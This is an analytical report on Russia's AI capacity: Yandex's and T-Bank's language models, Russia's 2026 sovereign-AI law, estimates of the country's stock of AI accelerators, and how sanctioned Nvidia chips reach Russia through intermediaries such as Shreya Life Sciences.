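Yandex's known training runs have barely grown since 2022. That year it trained YaLM-100B on 800 Nvidia A100s for 65 days, according to *Yandex*, a company profile by the cloud vendor immers.cloud. At 40% utilisation, that would be about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, though the real figure was probably lower. Yandex's largest run in the table used only a little more compute, which is about a seventh of what GigaChat 4 used and less than a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP typical of a strong 2026 model. Yandex may have used more for a Pro model that it hasn't described.

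### The model Yandex trained from scratch

Yandex released Alice AI Foundation on 21 September 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Ten days earlier, it had openly released another model trained from scratch, Alice AI Search Pretrain (CNews, *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain*, 2026). Foundation is a base model, larger and more general than Search Pretrain. Yandex plans to use what it learned from Foundation to build a single reasoning model for Alice.

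At 40% utilisation, Foundation's training would take about 230,000 H100-hours, or around 105 H100s running for 90 days. Yandex probably used more chips than that, because each layer has 512 small experts and sends a token through only ten of them plus one shared expert, and such models tend to leave chips waiting for data. At 10% utilisation, it would have needed about 420 H100s for the same 90 days. Yandex hasn't said what hardware it used, and it didn't disclose the development cost, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026).

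The experiments took a large share of the compute. The Alice AI Team trained four versions from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each to measure the effects of its new data, architecture and settings. Together these used almost half as much compute as the final run. The team also compared batch sizes in 2-trillion-token runs, and probably did dozens of smaller tests before these larger runs. The whole project took about six months.

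Several decisions suggest that the team was economising on chips. Its 8-billion-parameter model was good at picking out web pages rich in facts, but running it over the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, about as much as the final training run at 40% utilisation. The team first screened the pages with filters that needed less computation, which cut the GPU time more than tenfold while keeping about 95% of the relevant pages. It rewrote only about 30% of the factual pages into new forms because of the expense, and it rejected one method of stabilising training partly because it slowed each step by 5%. Every developer makes choices like these, but 200,000 GPU-hours would be a minor expense for a leading American laboratory.

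Yandex very likely trained the model from scratch, though there is some reason for doubt. The model's 48 layers, 512 experts and 80 billion parameters match Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, whose architecture was the starting point for Yandex's experiments. Yandex also published only the final checkpoint, not a series of checkpoints like GigaChat 3.5's. But Yandex replaced Qwen3-Next's attention layers and changed how information passes between layers, which would have made copied parameters awkward to use. It also openly admits that its previous model came from Qwen, and it published the new model's parameters, which anyone can compare with Alibaba's.

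Yandex's Alice AI Foundation model takes its attention method and the connections between its layers from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and its method of balancing work between experts from DeepSeek. Yandex also had unnamed "strong models" write solutions to programming problems for the training data. RT's *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026), a state media report, describes the model as free of third-party foreign components, which is true of its parameters at most.

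The model performs well for its size, especially in Russian. On HardMultiQA, Yandex's own test of difficult factual questions in Russian, it scored 67.9%, compared with 65.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has more than four times as many active parameters. On TriviaQA, an English test, it scored 79.0%, compared with 89.4% for DeepSeek's model. Yandex has shown that it can train a competitive small model, but not yet a large one.

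### T-Bank and the others

T-Bank released its first models, T-lite and T-Pro, in late 2024. Both build on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, while T-Pro 2.0 builds on Qwen 3. The model card for *T-pro-it-1.0* describes a first stage of continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens, mostly Russian text with some English to preserve the model's existing abilities. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Alibaba had trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so T-Bank's first stage added less than 1% to the original token count.

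T-Bank puts the saving at up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. This is less than the saving in pretraining compute, which makes sense because the bank still has to pay for staff, Russian data, experiments and post-training, and these cost about the same whichever base it uses.

MTS AI, a subsidiary of the mobile operator MTS, sells a model called Cotype but has published little about how it trained it. There is no good public evidence that either MTS or the social media company VK has trained a large language model from scratch. Smaller groups have also adapted foreign models. Chinese base models are popular, but Zero-Mistral-Small-24B is built on a French one.

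### What continued pretraining gives a developer, and what it doesn't

A developer that adds 1 trillion tokens to a model already trained on 36 trillion needs compute for only one thirty-seventh of the total tokens, and keeps most of the model's existing ability in mathematics, programming, English and following an argument. It can use its remaining chips for post-training and serving customers.

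Quality, as well as cost, is a reason to build on foreign models. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), T-Bank's paper on its second model, points out that early models pretrained mainly for Russian were weaker than multilingual ones such as Alibaba's Qwen. A company with a few hundred accelerators may get a better model by starting from Qwen than by training its own, even if it is willing to spend longer on training.

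The foreign models lack local knowledge. On Yandex's test of expert legal questions in Russian, the base version of Alice AI LLM scored 46.5%, while four foreign base models scored between 22.5% and 40.5%. Yandex based the test on questions its users ask, so the comparison favours Yandex, but a Russian company also needs its model to answer those questions.

Continued pretraining teaches a developer less about building a model than training from scratch does, because a company that only adapts finished models doesn't have to solve the same problems. When Yandex moved to training from scratch, the Alice AI Team found that some of its methods no longer worked. Rewriting encyclopedia pages in several styles had helped Alice AI LLM remember facts, but the gain faded in longer runs because each useful fact made up a smaller share of a much larger collection, so the team had to rewrite many more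 pages. The training error also jumped suddenly, which hadn't happened in smaller models, and the team tried several remedies before finding one that worked without slowing the training.

If Alibaba and other Chinese developers stopped releasing their models' parameters, the models that Russian companies have already downloaded would keep working. T-Bank could continue to improve Qwen 3 with new data and better post-training. But it couldn't repeat its move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, which gave it a stronger base model that it didn't have to pretrain. Its models would gradually fall behind those of companies with access to new base models.

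To replace such a base with a model pretrained on the scale of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a Russian company would need about 3.3 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, roughly fifteen times what Yandex's Foundation needed. Sber has done a run of that size. If the Chinese releases ended, T-Bank could build on Sber's openly licensed GigaChat 4, although a 708-billion-parameter model is much harder to adapt and serve than one with 32 billion. Foundation would be a more practical base for a small team. Russia therefore has a fallback, but its quality would depend on how many chips Sber and Yandex could get.

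### The 2026 AI law

Russia's first federal AI law, which President Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July, took effect on 1 September 2026. It applies to models with at least 1 billion parameters, so it covers every model in the table whose size is known. It names technological independence, state support for Russian developers and promotion abroad as national goals.

The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* describes the two categories of model that the law creates. For a "sovereign" model, a Russian developer must control the model throughout its life cycle and be able to reproduce it fully. A "national" model can include foreign components with open licences if the Russian developer controls them. Both must generate their answers and store their data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Both must also pass a government check for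 compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Stricter rules on which large models qualify take effect in March 2027.

The full reproducibility requirement probably excludes any model with a Chinese base from the sovereign category. Yandex has Qwen's parameters, but it has neither Alibaba's training data nor a full record of the training, so it couldn't recreate Alice AI LLM from scratch. Alice AI LLM and T-Pro could still qualify as national models, because Alibaba released their bases under an open licence. They would also have to pass the values check, and a Chinese base may have political biases that the developer has to train away.

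Foundation and the recent GigaChat models are the obvious candidates for sovereign status, but even their status could depend on details that the March 2027 rules will have to settle. Regulators could count training text written by a Chinese model as a foreign component, or ignore it. They could ask a developer to prove reproducibility by documenting its data and code, or by repeating a training run, which for GigaChat 4 would take millions of GPU-hours. None of the conditions the Atlantic Council describes concerns the origin of the chips, so a company could presumably train a sovereign model on Nvidia hardware.

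Until then, "sovereign" has no settled legal test, and Russian companies use the word loosely. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive who chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, an association of Russian AI companies, has named Yandex's Alice AI family as part of the foundation of Russia's sovereign AI. He included Alice AI LLM, the model built on Qwen.

The law gives companies a reason to train from scratch even when adapting a Chinese model would be cheaper. The strength of that reason depends on the state contracts and subsidies that sovereign status brings. Yandex began work on Foundation around the spring of 2026, while the ministry was preparing the law and before Putin signed it, so the prospect of sovereign status may have influenced the decision. A desire for better control over its models would explain the decision equally well.

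### New dependence or sensible economy?

The Russia Program argues that Russia has replaced its dependence on American technology with dependence on Chinese technology. Russian developers work with Chinese models because these are available, which ties the developers to Chinese technical standards and priorities. The Russia Program sees a precedent in Russia's register of domestic software, which from 2016 gave listed products an advantage in state purchasing but didn't restrict foreign open-source code. Companies could comply on paper without developing much of their own, and the national category in the AI law leaves them similar room to do so. The Atlantic Council adds that Russia wants to sell technological independence to other countries using systems that contain foreign components.

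The Russia Program's claim that Russian companies can fine-tune existing models but can't train them from scratch is out of date, because Sber and Yandex have since trained their own from scratch. The report's comparison with 2022 is also weaker than it looks. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP could withdraw their products and support within months, but nobody can switch off a model that a Russian company has downloaded. The report acknowledges this when it recommends that the United States release more open models.

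Given the saving, using Qwen makes economic sense for T-Bank. Yandex's experience also suggests that a company can start with a Chinese base model and become more independent later. Yandex used Qwen to get a large model into its assistant in 2025, developed its data methods on short training runs, and carried much of that work over to Foundation a year later.

Relying on foreign models is a greater risk for the country than for any one company. If every Russian developer adapted foreign models, nobody in Russia would learn how to keep a long pretraining run stable, and none of them could make further progress if Chinese developers stopped releasing models. Two experienced teams are enough to prevent that, and Russia has them at Sber and Yandex. Dependence on Chinese models is therefore a smaller obstacle to frontier training than the supply of accelerators.

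## How many AI chips does Russia have?

Russia's data centres probably hold AI chips equivalent to about 12,000 H100s, although the evidence is also consistent with 5,000 or 30,000. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nobody publishes a reliable count for Russia, so any estimate has to combine data on a few well-documented supercomputers, a round figure from industry executives, and market data that gives an upper limit on purchases.

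### The clusters from before the cut-off

Russian companies bought their best-documented AI machines legally between 2019 and 2021. The November 2021 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers included seven Russian systems (ICT.Moscow, 2021). Yandex owned three and Sber two. Moscow State University and the mobile operator MTS each had one, ranked much lower.

Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists 1,592 A100 GPUs in Chervonenkis, the largest of the seven supercomputers. ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) and *Lyapunov* (2021) give similar details for Yandex's other two.

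The chip counts for Sber's machines are calculated from the "cores" listed in TOP500's *SberCloud*, which include both ordinary processor cores and the processing blocks inside the accelerators. Each server in Christofari Neo has 128 processor cores and eight A100s with 108 blocks each, for a total of 992. The listed total of 98,208 therefore means 99 servers and 792 A100s, which fits the "more than 700" that Data Center Dynamics reported. The same method gives 1,200 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, for the first Christofari.

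One way to convert these to H100-equivalents is to compare peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, an A100 at 312 trillion and a V100 at 125 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 and a V100 as 0.13.

| Cluster | Owner | Year | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | Sber | 2019 | 1,200 V100 | 150 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 2021 | 792 A100 | 250 |
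| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 2021 | 1,592 A100 | 500 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 2021 | 1,088 A100 | 340 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 2021 | 1,096 A100 | 350 |
| Total before the cut-off | | | 5,768 | About 1,600 |
| Moscow State University's machine | Moscow State University | 2023 | Unclear | 100 to 400 |

*Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* (Shilov) describes the university's 2023 machine. The machine's 400 petaflops can't be compared directly with the 21.5 that Chervonenkis scored in the TOP500, because that ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly needs. In 16-bit arithmetic, Chervonenkis has a peak of about 500 petaflops. If the university also counted 16-bit operations, its machine is equivalent to about 400 H100s. If it used Nvidia's highest figure for the H100, which assumes 8-bit numbers and that half of them are zero, the machine is equivalent to only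 about 100.

Russia's older supercomputers still seem to be in service. TOP500 (2026) ranked Galushkin 134th in June 2026, down from 36th in 2021. The ranking includes no newer Russian clusters, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because owners choose whether to submit their machines, and a company that has bought sanctioned chips through middlemen has good reason not to.

### Evidence of newer chips

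Sber almost certainly has newer AI chips than those in its two Christofari supercomputers. Together, the two machines equal about 400 H100s and would have needed almost a year to train GigaChat 4, which Sber released less than five months after GigaChat 3.5. They also lack the hardware for GigaChat 3.5's 8-bit training. With a reasonable allowance for experiments and failed runs, the two models would have required the equivalent of 1,000 to 2,000 H100s running for a year. Some of these chips could be outside Russia, but Sber would have trouble renting so many under the sanctions.

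This goes against Urusov's early forecast in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (2023) that the computing power available to Russian companies and agencies would keep falling because the country couldn't replace imported processors. Urusov was right that Russian factories couldn't replace the imports. But the forecast was about general-purpose processors and servers, and it underestimated how many foreign chips would still enter the country.

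Russian server makers also design servers for newer Nvidia chips. YADRO, one of the largest, announced support for the H200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in February 2026, according to www1.ru (2026). It tested servers with up to four H200s. These tests show that the company had a few H200s, but not how many it can sell.

Russian data centres had about 10,000 graphics processors in March 2025, according to the only national count, in www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). A vice president of the telecoms company Rostelecom said Russia would need 70,000 by 2030, and a director at MTS's cloud business agreed. Both companies sell data-centre services, so they benefit if the shortage looks severe.

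The 10,000 figure is a round number, and the article doesn't break it down by chip type. If it includes the five Sber and Yandex clusters, about 4,200 other chips remain. These would add 1,300 H100-equivalents if they were all A100s, or 4,200 if they were all H100s, for a national total of roughly 3,000 to 6,000 H100-equivalents. If the executives left out the five clusters, adding all 10,000 chips under the same assumptions would bring the total to roughly 5,000 to 12,000.

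### What the import figures miss

Trade data suggest a much harsher cut-off. The Wall Street Journal analysed United Nations figures and found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84% from before the war. The share of these imports that came from China and Hong Kong rose from 22% in 2021 to 92% in what appears to be 2024, according to To Vima, which republished the article.

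The 84% is a fall in yearly imports, not in the number of chips Russia has, and the A100s it bought in 2021 still work. The figure also doesn't translate directly into computing power, because an H100 does three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100 for perhaps twice the price.

The larger problem is unrecorded trade. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022, so analysts rely on what other countries report selling to it. Those figures omit sales where the dealer hid the destination, and accelerators shipped inside complete servers may fall under a different customs category.

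Recorded imports of general-purpose processors can fall far short of actual imports. The Insider found that Russia imported only $13 million worth of processors made by Intel, Altera and AMD in 2024. Yet Russian customers received 140,000 to 150,000 servers that year, according to figures from the electronics maker Fplus in CNews' *Российский парадокс* (2026). That is about $90 of recorded processors per server, when a single server processor usually costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. Many processors must have arrived inside finished machines or under other descriptions. Accelerators could be undercounted in the same way, although the size of the error may be quite different.

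Counts of domestic servers also don't separate local production from imports, because some suppliers pass off foreign servers as Russian products (www1.ru, *Russian Server Market Drops by 15%*, 2025).

### How many chips could Russia's spending buy?

Spending estimates avoid some of these problems, since a buyer has to pay for a chip regardless of how it is declared at customs. The research firm TAdviser valued the Russian market for GPU-based AI accelerators at 62.7 billion rubles in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. Nvidia-based cards made up about 84% of the units sold, and the most popular model was the RTX 4060.

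The RTX 4060 is a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory and an American list price of $299. It can run a small language model, but just holding GigaChat 4 in memory during training would take about 1,400 cards, and they lack the fast links that would let them work together. The number of units sold is therefore a poor measure of training capacity.

Consumer cards could make up most of the units sold even if most of the money went to data-centre chips. A hundred thousand RTX 4060s at $400 each would cost $40 million, around 5% of the market. For an upper bound, one can assume that all the money went to data-centre chips.

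bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* converts 23.4 billion rubles to $280 million, a rate of about 84 rubles to the dollar. At that rate, the 2025 market was worth about $750 million.

The price is harder to establish, because dealers in the gray market don't publish dependable ones. A July 2026 lecture on the website of Moscow State University's nuclear physics institute estimates $50,000 for an accelerator of the H200 or B200 class. This is a world price that spreads the cost of a whole data centre over its accelerators:

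$750 million ÷ $50,000 = 15,000 accelerators a year.

If TAdviser counted only the cards, $50,000 is too high a price to divide by. If Russian buyers pay a large premium, it may be too low. The result changes as follows:

| Assumed price | Basis | Accelerators for $750 million |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | A low ordinary price for an H100 card alone | 30,000 |
| $32,000 | Average cost per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 | 23,000 |
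| $50,000 | The lecture's estimate | 15,000 |
| $75,000 | The lecture's estimate plus a hypothetical 50% premium | 10,000 |

The newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so 15,000 of them would equal about 34,000 H100s. A generous upper limit is therefore around 35,000 H100-equivalents a year. Actual purchases were certainly lower, because some of the money went on gaming cards and other small cards.

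TAdviser could have missed large private deals, which would make this ceiling too low. The size of the whole Russian server market provides a check. Fplus estimated that market at 180 billion rubles (about $2.1 billion) in 2025, and the server maker Yadro agreed. If Russian buyers had spent all of that on accelerators at $50,000 each, they would have bought about 43,000.

The 20% growth in the accelerator market may reflect higher prices rather than more chips. Server sales grew 30% in rubles in 2025, but the number of servers sold stayed the same. Fplus attributes the increase mainly to higher prices for memory and storage drives, with some items in state purchasing rising more than tenfold. Accelerators also contain a lot of expensive memory.

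### An estimate for the whole country

The March 2025 stock was probably equivalent to 3,000 to 6,000 H100s, assuming that the executives counted the Sber and Yandex clusters. If H100-class chips at $50,000 each then made up a fifth to two fifths of accelerator spending, buyers would have added 3,000 to 6,000 a year, or about 5,000 to 10,000 by December 2026. That would bring the total to between 8,000 and 16,000, with a midpoint of 12,000. The share of spending is a guess, and it affects the total more than any other assumption. If buyers spent almost all the money on data-centre chips, the total would be around 30,000. If most of the existing chips are A100s and few H100s have arrived since, it could be as low as 5,000.

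Russian companies spent 65.5 billion rubles on AI cloud services in 2025, according to a study by the cloud provider Selectel and the analysts Apple Hills Digital (reported in CNews, *Российский рынок облачных сервисов для ИИ достиг 65,5 млрд руб*, 2026). That would pay for about 18,000 H100s rented around the clock for a year at $5 an hour. The figure can't settle how many chips Russia has, because it also includes software platforms for building AI systems and many rented chips stand idle part of the time. But it makes a national stock of only 2,000 or 3,000 H100-equivalents hard to believe.

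Epoch AI can't easily fill the gap, because it estimates global chip sales from makers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' figures. A chip that Nvidia sold to an Asian dealer would be counted in the global total even if it ended up in Moscow, but the sales figures wouldn't show that it went to Russia. Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers do give a sense of scale. In December 2025, SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers it covers, was using about fifty times as many H100-equivalents as all of Russia probably has a year later.

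Russia's neighbours are also buying chips on a larger scale. Nvidia, AMD and Chinese makers shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. In Armenia, a country of about 3 million people, the company Firebird plans to install more than 70,000 of Nvidia's newest chips by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. That is the number the Rostelecom executive wanted for all of Russia by 2030, and each of Firebird's chips is at least twice as fast as an H100.

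### Why the chips can't all join one run

If Russia could connect 12,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eight months at 40% utilisation. But these chips belong to competing companies, universities and cloud providers, and are spread across many buildings.

The links between sites would be too slow for the chips to combine their results after every training step. For GigaChat 4, at two bytes per parameter, each exchange would mean sending about 1.4 terabytes, which would take almost two minutes over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. If 1,600 H100s processed 16 million tokens in each step, they would finish the arithmetic in about six seconds, so they would be waiting for roughly 95% of the time.

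Engineers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before combining the results. Google DeepMind researchers published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It could let a few large Russian sites train a model together, though the model might be worse. In the basic version, each site still has to hold a full copy of the model, which takes at least 140 H100s for GigaChat 4.

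That excludes many owners. South Ural State University says one of its machines has 18 accelerators: four A100s, eight V100s and six A30s, a smaller Nvidia model. Together they have about 0.7 terabytes of memory, far less than GigaChat 4 needs. Mixing chip models also wastes some of the faster chips' capacity. When all the chips must finish a step before the next one starts, an H100 given the same share of work as an A100 is idle about two thirds of the time.

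Most chips are also already in use. Companies that answer customers' questions with a language model need accelerators around the clock, and a cloud provider can't take back rented servers for three months without breaking its contracts. CNews' study of the AI infrastructure market (2026) found in interviews with customers and manufacturers that most Russian buyers want balanced systems for running models rather than the largest clusters. New purchases therefore tend to spread chips across many smaller systems.

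There is little spare capacity to borrow. The IT company T1 told TASS in November 2025 that a limited supply of accelerators and high-power racks would keep holding back the market. A year later, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* still described a "chip hunger" among Russian companies.

On 2 November 2026, Putin decreed that non-state data-centre operators must reserve 10% of their space and capacity for government use (Baxtel, *Data Center News*, 2026). Even if operators applied this to AI chips, the government would get only small groups of them in many separate halls. The same decree allows Russian companies to use data centres abroad with the approval of the FSB, the security service, so more of their computing power may fall outside a count of chips in Russia in future.

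The size of the largest cluster matters more for training than the national total. Chervonenkis, the largest cluster that its owner has described in detail, is equivalent to about 500 H100s, and Sber probably has between 1,000 and 2,000 that can work together. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about five years on 1,600 H100s at 40% utilisation.

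## How do banned chips reach Russia, and can enough of them arrive?

Dealers in countries that don't apply Western sanctions buy banned chips and sell them on to Russian companies, a trade known as gray importing. One Indian company shipped almost 9,000 accelerators to Russia in five months of 2024, several times what Sber needs for its largest models. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about four times as many chips as that company shipped, and Russia could perhaps get them with enough money and luck. Gray importing can't supply anywhere near the million H100-equivalents at the largest American site.

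### How a gray import works

The documented cases follow a similar pattern. A distributor buys servers in a country where the sale is legal. A trading firm, often in another country, exports them to Russia. A Russian trading company takes them through customs and sells them to the final user, whose name rarely appears in trade records. Payments go back through banks willing to risk American secondary sanctions.

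The early sales may be legal. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, an analysis by a company that tracks Chinese businesses, notes that dealers can legally sell advanced chips to countries not covered by an export ban. A later resale breaks US law. The US claims authority over that resale wherever it happens, but it has no police of its own to enforce the law in cities such as Mumbai or Shenzhen.

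Payment is the least documented step, because customs records list the shipper, the importer and the goods but not the bank. After the United States threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions in December 2023, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. These obstacles probably limit large orders more than small ones, though they didn't prevent the largest known order.

### The Shreya servers

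Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) revealed that order using data from two trade-tracking firms. Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Excerpts from the investigation in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* value the shipments at $300 million and name the importers as two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC.

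Each XE9680 server holds eight accelerators, so the shipments contained 8,888. The 998 servers with available specifications all had H100s, for a total of 7,984. The other 113 could have held Nvidia or AMD chips.

*NVIDIA AI Chips Are Ending Up in Russia via India* reports that Shreya began in Moscow in 1995 and sold about $22 million of medicines to Russia between January 2022 and August 2024. Its servers brought in almost fourteen times as much in five months. Between 2011 and 2013, it borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, a Moscow bank that later came under sanctions, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*. Shreya had been sending restricted technology to Russia since September 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* traces the 2024 servers to Malaysia.

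Shreya did not answer Bloomberg's questions. GZERO Media, in *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*, doubted that Washington could do much against an Indian company unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly supplied the middlemen. But on 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg published, the US Treasury put Shreya on its sanctions list along with hundreds of other companies and people. India's foreign ministry replied that the Indian companies on the list had not broken Indian law. The servers had left India about two months before the sanctions.

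A single well-connected cluster of all 7,984 H100s could have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a year at 40% utilisation, or GigaChat 4's pretraining in 18 days. Nobody has shown publicly who received the chips. Sber is an obvious candidate because it must have got newer chips from somewhere, but the importers could have divided the servers among dozens of customers or sold some abroad.

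The case also suggests that the earlier estimate of Russia's chip stock is low. The pre-war Sber and Yandex clusters plus Shreya's servers total more than 14,000 accelerators, well above the 10,000 that industry executives counted in March 2025. The executives probably missed many gray imports. If the H100s stayed in Russia, the national total for December 2026 is more likely to be 15,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents than 12,000.

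### Other routes

No other reported shipment is nearly as large as Shreya's, but one recent offer would have added a lot of computing power. WireScreen found several Chinese companies advertising restricted Nvidia chips to Russian customers on Telegram. On 12 October 2026 one of them, Runli Tech of Foshan, offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300, one of its most advanced chips. The servers were in Malaysia, and the company planned to ship them through Hong Kong to Russia or another country.

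Those 80 servers would contain 640 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they would equal almost 1,500 H100s, close to the 1,600 that could pretrain GigaChat 4 in 90 days. The advertisement doesn't prove that Runli Tech had the servers or found a buyer, but the offer was probably genuine, because trade data show that the company has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies in the past three years.

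The widest view of the smaller trade comes from a December 2026 investigation of customs data by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. It found that more than 300 companies, including firms in China, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia, had supplied Russia with Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion. Most had shipped only once.

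| Route | Reported evidence | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and India | Shreya's exports in 2024 | 1,111 servers |
| Malaysia and Hong Kong | Runli Tech's offer of October 2026 | 80 servers offered, with no proof of delivery |
| Mainland China | A Shenzhen vendor's statement that Russians buy Nvidia chips from him | None given |
| Turkey | A shipment of Nvidia equipment to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions | At least one shipment |
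| United Arab Emirates | Suppliers in Yle's customs data | No separate figure |
| Central Asia | Analysts' statements to the Wall Street Journal that buyers can get chips there | None given |

The Shenzhen vendor's remark comes from *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). The evidence for Central Asia is the weakest in the table because it rests on general statements rather than a particular shipment.

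Yle's total of about $108 million since 2022 is around a third of what Shreya's servers cost. The most likely explanation is that customs records list a Dell server as a Dell product, even when Nvidia's chips make up most of its value. A search for Nvidia goods would then find loose cards and modules but miss the servers that matter most for training.

### Drone modules are a different trade

Some of the Nvidia products that reach Russia end up in weapons rather than data centres. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) reports that investigators found Nvidia's Jetson chips in the wreckage of Russian weapons. *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* (Sokolov) describes one such weapon, the V2U drone, which uses a Jetson Orin module to navigate without satellites.

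A Jetson is a small computer that runs a trained model, such as one that recognises vehicles in camera images. Jetson Orin modules cost from a few hundred to about two thousand dollars and draw at most 60 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. The modules lack the fast links that training needs, so even large numbers of them would be of little use to Sber. They are much easier to smuggle than H100s. A thousand Jetsons, enough for a thousand drones, would fit in a van, whereas a thousand H100s in their servers weigh more than ten tonnes.

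WireScreen writes that Russia uses advanced chips mainly to support its defence industry. That may be true of chips in general, but an H100 server is too large and uses too much power to go in a missile. Russian server makers clearly expect demand from data centres. In December 2025 Delta Computers unveiled a machine that takes up to 20 of Nvidia's H200s. Its founder had admitted earlier that year, "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips".

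### Enforcement usually comes too late

Almost 80 of the 300 suppliers in Yle's data later came under US or EU sanctions, according to PressOrg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*. Since most suppliers shipped only once, sanctions often hit a company that has already made its only shipment, and its owners can register another. Sanctions hurt an established business like Shreya far more, because it has other customers, bank accounts and suppliers to lose.

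Prosecutors have pursued some of the smaller sellers. Finland has charged the chief executive of Luminor, a company in Vantaa that supplied Nvidia chips to Mayak at least once. A second Finnish company, Finnlife, appears in documents as a logistics intermediary for the shipment from Turkey. Its owner says the company broke no rules and EU customs cleared all its shipments.

American prosecutors have concentrated on chip smuggling to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to the country. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from one network, which had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Russia benefits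 indirectly from such networks because its buyers use some of the same dealers in Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Breaking up a network that serves China can therefore reduce Russia's supply too.

The strongest recent measure, in force since 19 November 2026, acts earlier in the chain by requiring exporters to get a US licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), justifies this by citing the high risk that dealers there will divert the chips. Both Shreya's servers and Runli Tech's came from Malaysia. On the day the rule took effect, Runli Tech warned its Russian customers that having stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed that it could be legally re-exported.

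The announcement may at first have made banned chips easier to get, the opposite of what Washington wanted. Stan, drawing on CNBC's reporting, writes that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since then. Those chips were meant for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, a business that the same rule restricts. Some of them could reach Russia before the surplus runs out. But Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which should make new stock much scarcer in 2027.

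### Can the trade grow to frontier scale?

People who know the Russian market tend to say that chips are available but not in bulk. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told the Wall Street Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale", according to To Vima. Shreya's exports are a good test of this because they show how fast one intermediary could work. The company shipped 1,111 servers in five months, a rate of about 2,700 a year.

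The Shreya servers cost an average of $260,000 each, or about $33,000 per accelerator, according to TechSpot's *Russia skirts sanctions, acquires Nvidia, AMD chips*. Western buyers were paying roughly the same, although importers sometimes declare less than they paid. By November 2026, however, a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million in China, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Russians who buy from the same vendors presumably pay at least as much.

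The table applies both prices to three sizes of cluster, assuming eight B300s per server and an American price of about $620,000:

| Cluster | B300 servers | Cost at the American price | Cost at $3.4 million each | Time at Shreya's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 4 in 90 days (1,600 H100-equivalents) | 87 | $54 million | $300 million | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (32,000) | 1,740 | $1.1 billion | $5.9 billion | 8 months |
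| Colossus 2 (1.11 million) | 60,000 | $37 billion | $205 billion | 23 years |

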